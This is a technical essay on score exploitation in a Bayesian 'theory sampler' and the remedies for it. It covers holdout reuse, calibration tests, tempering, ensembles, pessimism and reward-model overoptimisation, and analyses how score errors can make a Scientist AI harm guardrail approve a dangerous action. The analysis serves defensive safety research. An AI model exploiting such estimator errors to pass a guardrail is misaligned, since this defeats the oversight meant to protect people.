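A held-out set gives an unbiased test of a theory chosen without it, but the set becomes less trustworthy each time its results influence the choice. If useless theories pass a test 5% of the time and developers keep redrawing until one passes, they will need 20 draws on average to find a useless theory that passes.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the resulting bias. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ be the measured results of $m$ possible analyses, with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$, and let $S$ be the one that the analyst reports. If the noise in each result has Gaussian-like tails with spread $\sigma$, then

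$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_S - \mu_S]\big| \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(S;\phi)}$$

$I(S;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the measured results, in nats. It is zero if the analyst chooses without looking at the results, and at most $\ln m$ if they pick the best of $m$. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root dependence in their limit on reward optimisation to this analysis. In both cases, the more the noise in a score influences the choice, the further the chosen item's score can exceed its true value.

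Suppose theories are scored on 2,500 held-out observations, and a theory's lead over a baseline has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across observations. Its average lead then has a standard error of 0.01 nats. Picking the best of 1,000 theories can inflate the winner's average lead by up to $0.01\sqrt{2 \ln 1000} = 0.037$ nats per observation, compared with a true difference of 0.004 between A and B. Choosing at random among the 100 best theories lowers this limit to 0.021.

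Choosing one theory from many is only the simplest way to reuse held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 10,000 attributes and 10,000 examples in each of the training and held-out sets. The labels were random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, but about 50% on fresh data.

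Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out set. It compares each quantity's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two agree to within a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. In the same experiment, with a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was within 0.04 of the true accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the method still found a good classifier.

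The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of failures can grow only about quadratically, a restriction that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also emphasises. A theory sampler that exploits its estimator would produce failures constantly. The proven guarantee also requires about 1.7 million held-out observations to answer 1,000 queries to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one failure. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer observations.

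A second algorithm, SparseValidate, suits theories better because it accepts any yes-or-no test. The test could require each theory to beat a reference theory on the held-out data by some margin, using exact scores. If the reference is true, a false theory chosen in advance beats it by at least $c$ nats with probability at most $e^{-c}$. Reusing the data multiplies that bound by the number of possible sequences of earlier answers. With 1,000 tests and at most three passes, there are about 167 million sequences, so a margin of 26 nats keeps the chance that any given test wrongly passes a theory below one in a thousand. The required margin stays small as long as passes are rare and the developers reveal only whether each theory passed.

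### Calibration on simulated data

Simulation-based calibration tests the whole inference procedure instead of a single theory. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a loop that needs no exact posterior:

1. Draw parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from them.
3. Run the inference on that dataset and draw $L$ samples from the resulting posterior.
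4. Record how many of the samples lie below the original parameters.

If the inference is correct, the original parameters and the samples come from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to $L$ is equally likely. After many repetitions, a histogram of the ranks should be flat. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope indicates bias.

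*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that a calibration test that ranks only the parameters can't detect a procedure that ignores the data and returns the prior. The paper's version of the test can rank any quantity that depends on both parameters and data, and the paper recommends the likelihood. This version also breaks ties at random, which matters for theories because a sampler may draw the same one many times.

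For a theory sampler, this means that theories can validly be ranked by estimated likelihood, even though the estimates may be wrong. Exploitation fills the sample with theories whose estimated likelihood is too high, so the theory that generated the data will rank too low. Suppose many theories fit almost equally well and the errors are independent and Gaussian. Then the generating theory scores higher than a fraction $\Phi(-\sigma/\sqrt{2})$ of the sampled ones on average, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fraction is 50% without errors, 24% at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.7% at $\sigma = 3$. The test can detect exploitation without any exact likelihoods, as long as the theories themselves generate the data. If the inference machine generates the data from its own version of each theory, the same errors affect both the data and the scores, and the ranks can look uniform despite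 exploitation.

Calibration over the prior also averages across cases that may have little to do with the real one. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior SBC* that opposite biases in two regions can cancel, and that a fault in a small region can disappear in the average. With a prior based on description length, a theory with a 100-bit description comes up about once in $10^{30}$ draws, so the test would run almost entirely on trivial theories.

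Säilynoja and colleagues therefore draw parameters from the posterior given the real data, simulate more data from them, and repeat the inference on the real and simulated data together. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, this revealed a fault that the original test had missed. They think biased inference is very unlikely to remain consistent as data are added, but it does in the example with A and B. The sampler draws B, the simulated data come from B, and the estimator's constant error again favours B, so the inference returns B every time and the test passes.

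Neither version of the test detects differences between real data and simulations. Talts and colleagues state that their check covers only the computation, and *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) makes the same point about calibration tests in general. Calibration tests can therefore miss extrapolation bias, which *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) names as a cause of overconfident posteriors.

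*BilbyFlow* (2026) tested a tool for analysing gravitational waves on 512 simulated signals in artificial Gaussian noise and another 512 in real detector noise. The tool was well calibrated in the artificial noise but slightly overconfident in the tails in the real noise, because its likelihood assumed Gaussian noise. The usable fraction of samples after reweighting was about the same in both, since it measures how well the network matches the assumed likelihood, not whether that likelihood is right.

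A test that combined known answers with real noise exposed the problem. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses such cases for correction as well, by adjusting a simulation-trained posterior with a small set of real measurements whose parameters are known. For theories, the equivalent would be settled scientific questions, but the answers are probably in a language model's training data.

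### AI-written hypotheses on withheld experiments

Murphy tests his agent's equations on experiments that the agent never sees. His chemistry benchmark has 57 problems. The table adds a third problem and a rival system to the two results given earlier. All the laws come from 15 experiments, and the table shows their errors on the withheld experiments. The pass mark is still 0.05.

| True law | Murphy's agent | LLM-AutoSciLab, a rival system |
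|---|---|---|
| Michaelis–Menten | 0.002, pass | 0.011, pass |
| Michaelis–Menten with an inhibitor and temperature | 0.033, pass | 0.750, fail |
| Power of the concentration | 0.115, fail | 0.018, pass |

Each system passes on two of the three. These are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often high-scoring hypotheses survive. The failures also don't measure exploitation of a learned likelihood, because Murphy's agent doesn't use one. WorldLLM does, and its hypotheses lost most of their benefit when Levy and colleagues reworded the game.

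Two of the four laws that passed contain parts that the true law lacks. The agent's law for the inhibited reaction is the correct one multiplied by three unnecessary fitted factors, and the rival's power law has an extra dependence on temperature. Murphy deliberately scores predictions rather than recovery of the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict the same outcomes. A withheld experiment can rule out a wrong clause only if the clause changes the prediction for that experiment.

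## Regularisation: priors, tempering, ensembles and pessimistic scores

Held-out data and independent evaluators expose overrated theories after the sampler has drawn them. Developers can also change the score itself, so that the sampler draws fewer of them. Up to a constant, the sampler trains on the log-reward

$$\ln R(T) = -\ell(T)\ln 2 + \ln \hat{P}(D \mid T)$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits. Developers can charge more for length, give the estimated likelihood less weight, or replace it with a more cautious estimate.

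### The description-length prior

The prior already provides one defence. If an exploit takes $k$ extra bits to state, the prior lowers its log-score by $k \ln 2$ nats, or about 35 nats for a 50-bit clause. This is enough to stop the exploit if the error it triggers stays below 35 nats however much data arrive.

A prior that penalises description length isn't enough when the estimator's total error grows with the data. If the error favours an exploit by 0.01 nats per observation, it offsets the penalty for 50 extra bits after about 3,500 observations. After 100,000 observations the error is 1,000 nats, which would offset the penalty for 1,443 extra bits.

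Fifty bits are also enough to encode a useful phrase. In a language of 1,024 equally probable words, each word takes ten bits, so "as a meteorologist would say" takes 50. Suppose this phrase leads the network to credit the garden-spirits theory with the seasonal pattern. The theory then gains 0.19 nats per morning, which offsets the 50 bits after about 180 mornings.

Many long theories can also outweigh a good theory together, even if each has little weight. Suppose one in a million of all possible 50-bit additions to a good theory makes the network overrate the result by 20 nats. Each of these additions gains 20 nats from the network's error and loses 35 from the prior, so the extended theory has less than a millionth of the good theory's weight. But there are more than a billion of them, and together they have about 485 times the good theory's weight. The length of the additions cancels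 out, as it did for the ten-bit clauses added to the lawn theory, so the prior's protection depends on how rare the successful additions are. If they make up one in a million, the prior offsets only 13.8 nats of overrating.

This may do little harm if the billion additions make unrelated claims, since averaging over them could still give nearly the right answers about lawns. It does more harm if the wordings that mislead the network tend to make the same false claim.

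Developers could penalise description length more heavily, with a prior proportional to $2^{-c\,\ell(T)}$ and $c$ above one. At $c = 2$ the billion additions together have negligible weight. But the penalty also applies to true theories, so a true 50-bit term must now improve the fit by 69 nats instead of 35 to overcome it. With exact scores, the gain from a true term grows with the data and eventually exceeds the penalty. The gain from an exploit that relies on a constant error per observation also grows with the data, so a larger $c$ only delays the exploit.

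The language theories are written in may matter more than the penalty per bit. A formal language for causal models cannot express "as a meteorologist would say", so the sampler cannot use that exploit. The formal language also excludes every theory that only ordinary prose can express.

### Tempering the likelihood

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem called misspecification, in which none of a model's candidates matches the process that produced the data. If the network's probabilities sum to one, a sampler that trains on them does ordinary Bayesian inference over the network's versions of the theories. All of these versions can be wrong even if one of the theories is right.

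More data generally don't correct misspecification, as Jewson (2026) explains in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Under standard conditions, the posterior settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the real process. For a theory sampler, this is the theory whose likelihood, as estimated by the network, is closest to the real process, even if another theory's exact likelihood is closer.

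One common remedy, part of a family of methods called generalised Bayes, raises the likelihood to a power $w$ below one. Applied to the sampler, it gives

$$q_w(T) \propto P(T)\,\hat{P}(D \mid T)^w = P(T)\,P(D \mid T)^w\,e^{w\,\varepsilon(T)}$$

Statisticians call the result a tempered, fractional or power posterior. At $w = 1$ it is the ordinary posterior and at $w = 0$ it is the prior. With 10,000 observations and $w = 0.01$, the data have the weight of 100 observations.

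Tempering has worked well in small statistical models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that ordinary Bayesian inference can be inconsistent in simple regression problems, so that more data need not lead it to the best available model. Their method, SafeBayes, learns the power $w$ from the data and gave encouraging results on the same problems. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) reports further cases, some with real data, where tempering substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes. Tempering also counters false confidence. When a model is misspecified, its 95% regions may contain the right answer far less than 95% of the time, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) examines how well different choices of $w$ correct this.

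But tempering shrinks the true evidence by the same factor as the error. In the earlier example of theories A and B, now with 10,000 observations, equal priors isolate the effect of the likelihood. A's true log-likelihood is 40 nats higher than B's, but the estimator overestimates B's by 100 nats, so B leads by 60.

| Power w | Draws of A with exact scores | Draws of A with the faulty estimator |
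|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost all | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Tempering with a smaller power lowers the probability the sampler gives to the wrong theory, B, but B still has the highest probability at every power above zero. With exact scores, a smaller power lowers the probability of the right theory instead.

Tempering can reverse a ranking only by letting the prior outweigh the likelihood. In the original example A's description is ten bits shorter, so A overtakes B once $w$ falls below about 0.12. This helps only because the true theory, A, happens to be shorter. If A were ten bits longer instead, then with exact scores it would lead B by 33 nats at $w = 1$ but trail B by 3 nats at $w = 0.1$.

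Tempering does help with large groups of comparable theories. In the example with a million theories whose errors per observation vary with a spread of 0.01 nats, the sampler froze after 526 observations and then behaved like a maximiser. At $w = 0.01$ it would freeze only after 52,600. With 10,000 observations it would still spread its draws over about 600,000 theories, with a mean error of 100 nats instead of the maximiser's 526. But if true scores also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, tempering multiplies both the average true gain, $\tau^2$, and the average error, $\sigma^2$, by $w$, so errors make up the same share of the total gain. For heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{w\varepsilon}$ is infinite for any $w > 0$, so tempering fails in the same way as the KL penalty.

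The KL penalty in language-model training is the same device, with $w$ corresponding to $1/\lambda$ for a penalty of strength $\lambda$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the loss from a faulty reward depends on $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$.

How to choose $w$ is still an open research question, according to *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024). Grünwald and van Ommen's method tends to pick a small power when the ordinary posterior hasn't concentrated. A posterior from which a sampler draws anything other than B only once in $10^{23}$ draws has concentrated almost completely, so the method would probably leave $w$ near one just when the error is largest.

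Developers could instead measure $\tau$ and $\sigma$ on theories small enough to score exactly. If true scores and estimation errors are Gaussian and independent, the best guess of a theory's true score is the average score plus $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$ times the estimated score's deviation from that average. With $\tau = 40$ and $\sigma = 20$, this gives a tempering power of 0.8. Tempering corrects the excess confidence caused by independent noise but doesn't change the ranking of the theories.

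### Ensembles and worst-case scores

Unlike tempering, an ensemble can change the ranking. Developers train $k$ estimators and combine their scores $s_1(T), \dots, s_k(T)$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining reward models:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i s_i, \qquad s_{\min} = \min_i s_i, \qquad s_{\text{unc}} = \bar{s} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

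Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose five estimators all score theory A correctly, four of them overrate theory B by 100 nats, and the fifth scores B correctly. A's true lead over B, including the prior, is 47 nats. Averaging the scores leaves B overrated by 80 nats, so B wins by 33. Taking the minimum uses the one correct score for B, so A wins by 47.

Coste and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard to label responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, since people often disagree about which response is better. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

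In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, or 8.4 nats of divergence, there was no overoptimisation when the ensemble was scored by its minimum or with a penalty for disagreement between members. Scoring by the average led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of four or five members seemed to be large enough.

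With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their average, but only by about 20% when it optimised the penalised score. This suggests that the penalty worked by steering the policy away from responses that only some of the proxies overrated.

This benefit depends on the members making different errors. If each network's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two networks' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ networks has an error variance of

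$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

For Gaussian errors below the freezing threshold, this variance is also the mean error of the sampled theories. With $\sigma = 5$ nats it takes these values:

| Correlation between errors | One network | Five networks | A hundred networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 15 | 12.6 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 23 | 22.5 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimising the average of $n$ reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. They assume that the models' errors average to zero for every response, which corresponds to the first row of the table, and leave systematic bias to future work.

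Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far real reward models depart from it. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned five reward models from each copy. The 25 models at each size were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about the responses that optimisation produced. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more and overrated the same responses. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model, so those ensembles were of the less diverse kind.

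On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A still larger model then compared the chosen summaries with ones from the unoptimised policy. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with ensembles that had separate pretraining runs.

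Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. When the researchers trained a chatbot for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length under one reward and omitted numbers under another. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging the scores or taking the minimum couldn't prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

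The two studies differ partly because Coste and colleagues used a model as the judge, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and looked for specific faults in the output. Later results support the more cautious finding. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from other models' judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but after long training the reward still rose while the share of correct answers fell. Much other recent work reduces the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of one network or average the weights of several. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes the members' errors more alike.

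An ensemble of likelihood estimators has an advantage over an ensemble of reward models because its members' scores can be compared directly. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the responses. If the model is trained on comparisons, the minimum across an ensemble is therefore meaningless unless training also fixes that constant, as Eisenstein and colleagues had to ensure. A likelihood estimator's log-probabilities can't shift in this way if its probabilities sum to one over datasets.

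Shared errors are probably a greater problem for theories than for chatbots, though. Five networks trained on ordinary text would all have learned that November is wet, and all five might wrongly treat this as a prediction of the garden-spirit theory. Developers would get more varied errors by combining different ways of estimating a likelihood, such as a trained network, a sampling method and a variational bound, than by changing the random seed.

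### Pessimism about unfamiliar inputs

A single network can also learn to give low scores to inputs unlike its training data. Engineers use this approach in offline design, where they want the best protein, robot or material but have only a fixed set of past experiments. The plain method fits a network $\hat{f}(x)$ to the measured values, then improves a design by following the network's gradient. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explain why it fails. Valid designs fill only a thin region of a very large space, and outside that region the network's predictions are unreliable and sometimes far too high. The gradient leads toward these overestimates, so the optimiser can end at a design that scores highly but performs badly or isn't valid.

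Their remedy runs the same optimiser during training to find designs that the network is likely to overrate. They call the distribution of these designs $\mu$, write $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, and minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[\hat{f}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat{f}(x)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(\hat{f}(x) - y)^2\big]$$

The bracket after $\alpha$ lowers the predictions for designs the optimiser found and raises them for designs in the data. The last term keeps predictions close to the measurements. The final search starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training, so it stays where the network was trained not to overestimate. Under several assumptions, Trabucco and colleagues prove that the learned score doesn't exceed the true one near the data. Their method outperformed all the others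 compared on four of seven tasks, and it beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall.

If the constant $\alpha$ is too small, the network still scores unfamiliar designs too highly, and if it is too large, the optimiser never leaves the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ automatically so that the average score of the designs the optimiser finds exceeds that of the known ones by at most a fixed margin.

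Pessimism has since become common for reward models too. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and others that a policy trained on the most likely reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, if the comparisons cover the relevant responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes a method that estimates a reward model's uncertainty from a linear approximation and subtracts it from the reward, which takes less computation than an ensemble.

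For a theory sampler, developers could use the sampler's draws as $\mu$ and theories with exact scores as $\mathcal{D}$. Training would then lower the score of any theory the sampler draws unless exact scores supported it. The sampler would no longer target the posterior, even approximately, because the penalty depends on which theories developers happen to have scored exactly.

### What pessimism costs new theories

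Pessimistic scoring penalises theories that nobody has thought of, which are the ones a scientific system is supposed to find. Suppose the margin in Trabucco and colleagues' method is 2 nats, and a new theory truly explains the data 40 nats better than the exactly scored theories do. If the sampler concentrates on the new theory, that theory's score can rise only about 2 nats above the scores of the others, and the remaining 38 nats of evidence have no effect.

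Taking the minimum score across an ensemble has the same drawback. If the members disagree equally about every theory, this lowers all the scores by a similar amount and largely preserves the differences between them. Otherwise, it most heavily penalises the theories on which the members disagree most. Suppose a new theory holds that dew wets the lawn on clear nights, and that it truly fits 0.004 nats per observation better than the familiar rain theory. Five estimators agree about rain, but their errors on dew have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 nats per observation. The lowest of five independent Gaussian errors is typically 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so worst-case scoring lowers the dew theory's score by 0.0116 nats per observation. After 10,000 observations it trails the rain theory by 76 nats, although its true lead is 40, and more data widen the gap.

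The penalty also lowers the scores of theories that the estimator already scores too low. A network with limited computation tends to give too low a score to true theories whose consequences are hard to derive, and the scores from its copies are likely to differ on those same theories.

Some penalty is still reasonable. Unfamiliar false theories greatly outnumber unfamiliar true ones, and a sampler that searches many of them will find those that the estimator overrates. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't show whether a given theory is underrated or overrated, so lowering its score is a guess that the theory is bad. More computation on that theory can settle the question.

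In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues plan something similar for the inference machine's answers. After the network's immediate output, the system would spend more time on a question by generating short explanations that reduce its uncertainty. The same idea can direct the scoring of theories. A theory that trails the leader by 30 nats, with an uncertainty of 5 nats in the difference, has almost no chance of being ahead and needs no further work. A theory that trails by 10 nats with an uncertainty of 20 has a 31% chance of being ahead, so a longer calculation is worthwhile. Developers should also rescore the leading theories when the estimators agree, since an exploit that misleads every estimator produces no disagreement.

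When a longer calculation is impractical, developers can carry the uncertainty into the posterior by having the system pick one of the five estimators at random for each draw and sample from the posterior it implies. In the example where only one of five estimators scores theory B correctly, this rule draws A a fifth of the time, whereas averaging the scores would almost never draw A and taking the minimum would almost always draw it. The rule doesn't favour or penalise unfamiliar theories, so the dew theory would keep a share of the draws as long as some estimators rank it first. But an exploit that misleads only one estimator in five would also get a fifth of the draws, which taking the minimum would have prevented.

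The sampler needs the identity of the estimator it is matching as an input. Without this input, a GFlowNet trained on scores from a randomly chosen estimator at each query would learn the mean of the log-scores, and the rule would reduce to plain averaging.

### Computational uncertainty and abstention

Bengio and colleagues propose putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities. Ordinary uncertainty about theories comes from too little data, but an approximate network adds "computational uncertainty", which shrinks with more computation, including further training on synthetic examples. They mainly use the intervals in a guardrail, which checks whether an action's probability of harm is below a threshold and lowers the threshold when the interval is wide.

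In the earlier example, two theories were equally good and only one predicted harm, but a 5-nat error in favour of the other theory lowered the estimated risk from 50% to 0.7%. If the system put an interval of ±5 nats around the estimated difference between the scores, the risk would range from 0.005% to 50%. A guardrail that used the upper end would reject the action.

The interval has to be valid for the theories that the sampler draws. A standard method is to score some theories exactly, measure the estimator's errors on them, and choose a width that covers 90% of those errors. For Gaussian errors with $\sigma = 3$ nats, the interval extends about 4.9 nats either way. But the sampler draws theories with large positive errors more often. Among many comparable theories, those it draws have a mean error of 9 nats, and the interval covers the errors of only about 9% of them.

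Developers can avoid this by measuring the errors on theories drawn from the trained sampler. The interval then covers the right share of future draws, and the mean error shows how much the estimator overrates these theories. This again requires exact scores, and the measurement becomes outdated whenever they retrain the sampler.

The system can abstain when an answer depends on theories whose score intervals are too wide to support it. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest that it could detect and reject queries designed to exploit the network's weaknesses. A system that abstains on uncertain theories would answer mostly questions for which familiar theories suffice. For research, it could instead list the uncertain theories with their intervals. A scientist who finds the dew theory on the list can test it by checking the grass after a clear night.

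## What exploited scores would mean for the safety of a Scientist AI

Abstaining is usually safer than giving a confident wrong answer, especially when a system serves as a guardrail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the guardrail estimate an action's probability of harm by averaging over all plausible theories, so that it can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. But if the sampler concentrates on one overrated theory, the average reflects little else.

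### A harm estimate from three theories

Suppose an AI agent runs a town's waterworks and proposes adding a new cleaning compound. Without the compound, the probability that people fall ill is 0.1%. The guardrail blocks any action that would raise this probability above 1%. Three theories explain 10,000 past measurements of the water. In the breakdown theory, the compound decays at once and does nothing; in the irritation theory, it upsets a few people's stomachs; and in the pipe theory, it reacts with the metal in old pipes.

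| Theory | Risk with the compound | Exact posterior | Posterior if the network overrates the breakdown theory by 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 0.1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Irritation | 2% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Pipe | 60% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average risk | | 6.7% | 0.17% |

The guardrail blocks the compound with exact scores but approves it with the faulty score. The block is mainly due to the pipe theory, which contributes 6 of the 6.7 percentage points in the guardrail's estimate. An error of 2.5 nats would have been enough to bring that estimate below 1%. Spread over 10,000 measurements, this error amounts to overestimating the probability of each one by about 0.025%.

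A more cautious rule would have the same problem. Suppose the guardrail blocked any action that was dangerous under at least one theory with a posterior above 5%. The exact posterior would trigger this rule, but the score error lowers the pipe theory's posterior to far below 5%.

Some errors do not reduce safety. Overrating the pipe theory by 5 nats raises the estimate to 57%, and the guardrail still blocks the compound. For a harmless action, a similar error would cause a false alarm, which only makes the system less useful. Underrating the pipe theory by 5 nats, however, lowers the estimate to 0.78%, and the guardrail approves the compound. Underrating like this may be common. Bengio and colleagues predicted in 2025 that theories requiring a lot of computation would score too low, and some serious dangers arise from interactions that are hard to compute.

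### The 2026 bound on dangerous Predictors

In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues state the guardrail's rule in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event $H$ by at least $\alpha$, compared with giving no prediction. In the waterworks example, a limit of 1% corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 2.3 nats. The compound actually raises the log-odds of illness by 4.3 nats, but the faulty score gives an estimated increase of only 0.55 nats.

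The paper's main theorem concerns the whole deployment. A Predictor $Q$ is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$, according to the exact posterior, by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose. The theorem states that at every step of training

$$\Pr(Q \text{ is dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same value of the training objective $J$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. Training can raise the fraction in any band by at most a factor of $C_{\text{bad}}$. After training, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ in each band, and so also on average over bands.

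If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. If training multiplied it by ten billion, the bound would allow a 1% chance. The theorem therefore depends on separate arguments that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

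They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would need many errors that fit together. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If each misjudgement occurs in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, all 10,000 occur together in a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of Predictors. They call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

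They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training is consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards a Predictor for what happens after deployment. Formally, they consider swaps of future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent. Training must treat a Predictor and its swapped version alike, so it can't favour a Predictor for bringing about one of those outcomes.

The authors also have to assume that the guardrail would be safe with the exact posterior. The rule for single releases doesn't guarantee this, because many releases could each raise the log-odds by less than $\alpha$ but together raise them by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$.

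### One overrated theory behind many answers

Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or compute. LawZero (2026) also excludes one-off honest mistakes in its announcement of the paper. Approving the cleaning compound is such a mistake, since a single wrong answer is enough to cause the harm.

The chatbot case is harder to classify. If the Predictor overrates a theory that agreeing with vulnerable users never harms them, it may underestimate the risk on all 10,000 critical turns. These mistakes are honest, because they come from limited computation and nothing in the system aims at harm. But they are also coordinated, because they all follow from the same theory.

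The theorem covers this case because it defines a dangerous Predictor by the harm that results, whatever the cause, and the paper explicitly includes ordinary approximation error among the possible causes. The weak point is the argument that such Predictors are rare. If one Predictor in a million in some band overrates the theory about agreeing with users, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in a million, however many turns the harm requires.

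According to an appendix to the paper, the estimated rarity can collapse if the errors that matter for harm lie along flat directions of the loss, meaning changes to the Predictor that barely affect $J$. If $J$ measured disagreement with the posterior by KL divergence, the error about the cleaning compound would add 0.18 nats to the loss on that one question. If such questions made up one in 10,000 of the training queries, they would add only 0.000018 nats to the average loss. The authors require training to give safety-relevant queries a minimum weight, which would increase the effect of such errors on the loss.

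Training could also raise the fraction of dangerous Predictors without any signal about harm. A network with random weights has no theories, so its errors on different questions needn't agree. Training rewards coherence, which encourages the network to answer related questions from the same theory, so an error in that theory's score shifts all those answers together. Bengio and colleagues write that training might accidentally concentrate on dangerous Predictors through ordinary features such as coherence, capability and fit to the data, and they intend $C_{\text{bad}}$ to account for this. They expect the effect to be limited because these features contain no direct information about which Predictors are dangerous.

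This expectation is reasonable if score errors are unrelated to harm, because an overrated theory is then as likely to exaggerate a danger as to hide it. But one shared error can bias thousands of answers in the same direction, so the chance that they all underestimate the risk may be close to the chance that this one error favors underestimation. If dangerous mechanisms are harder to compute than harmless ones, the errors will tend to hide danger.

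The authors suggest that researchers could measure some of this by training Predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. If none of 1,000 trained Predictors were dangerous, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that training produces a dangerous one less than about 0.3% of the time.

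### Whether an explanation would reveal the error

Bengio and colleagues address a related worry, that a Predictor might give a plausible explanation for a harmful answer. They argue that if the Explainer's statements don't support the answer, the probabilities $Q$ assigns are inconsistent with one another, which $J$ penalises.

In the waterworks example, the Explainer might propose the statement "the compound breaks down at once". Suppose $Q$ gives this statement a probability of 60%, with a risk of 0.1% if it is true and 16.5% if it is false. The explanation implies a risk of 6.7%. If $Q$'s direct answer is 0.17%, $J$ penalises the Predictor for the inconsistency, so the reply works here.

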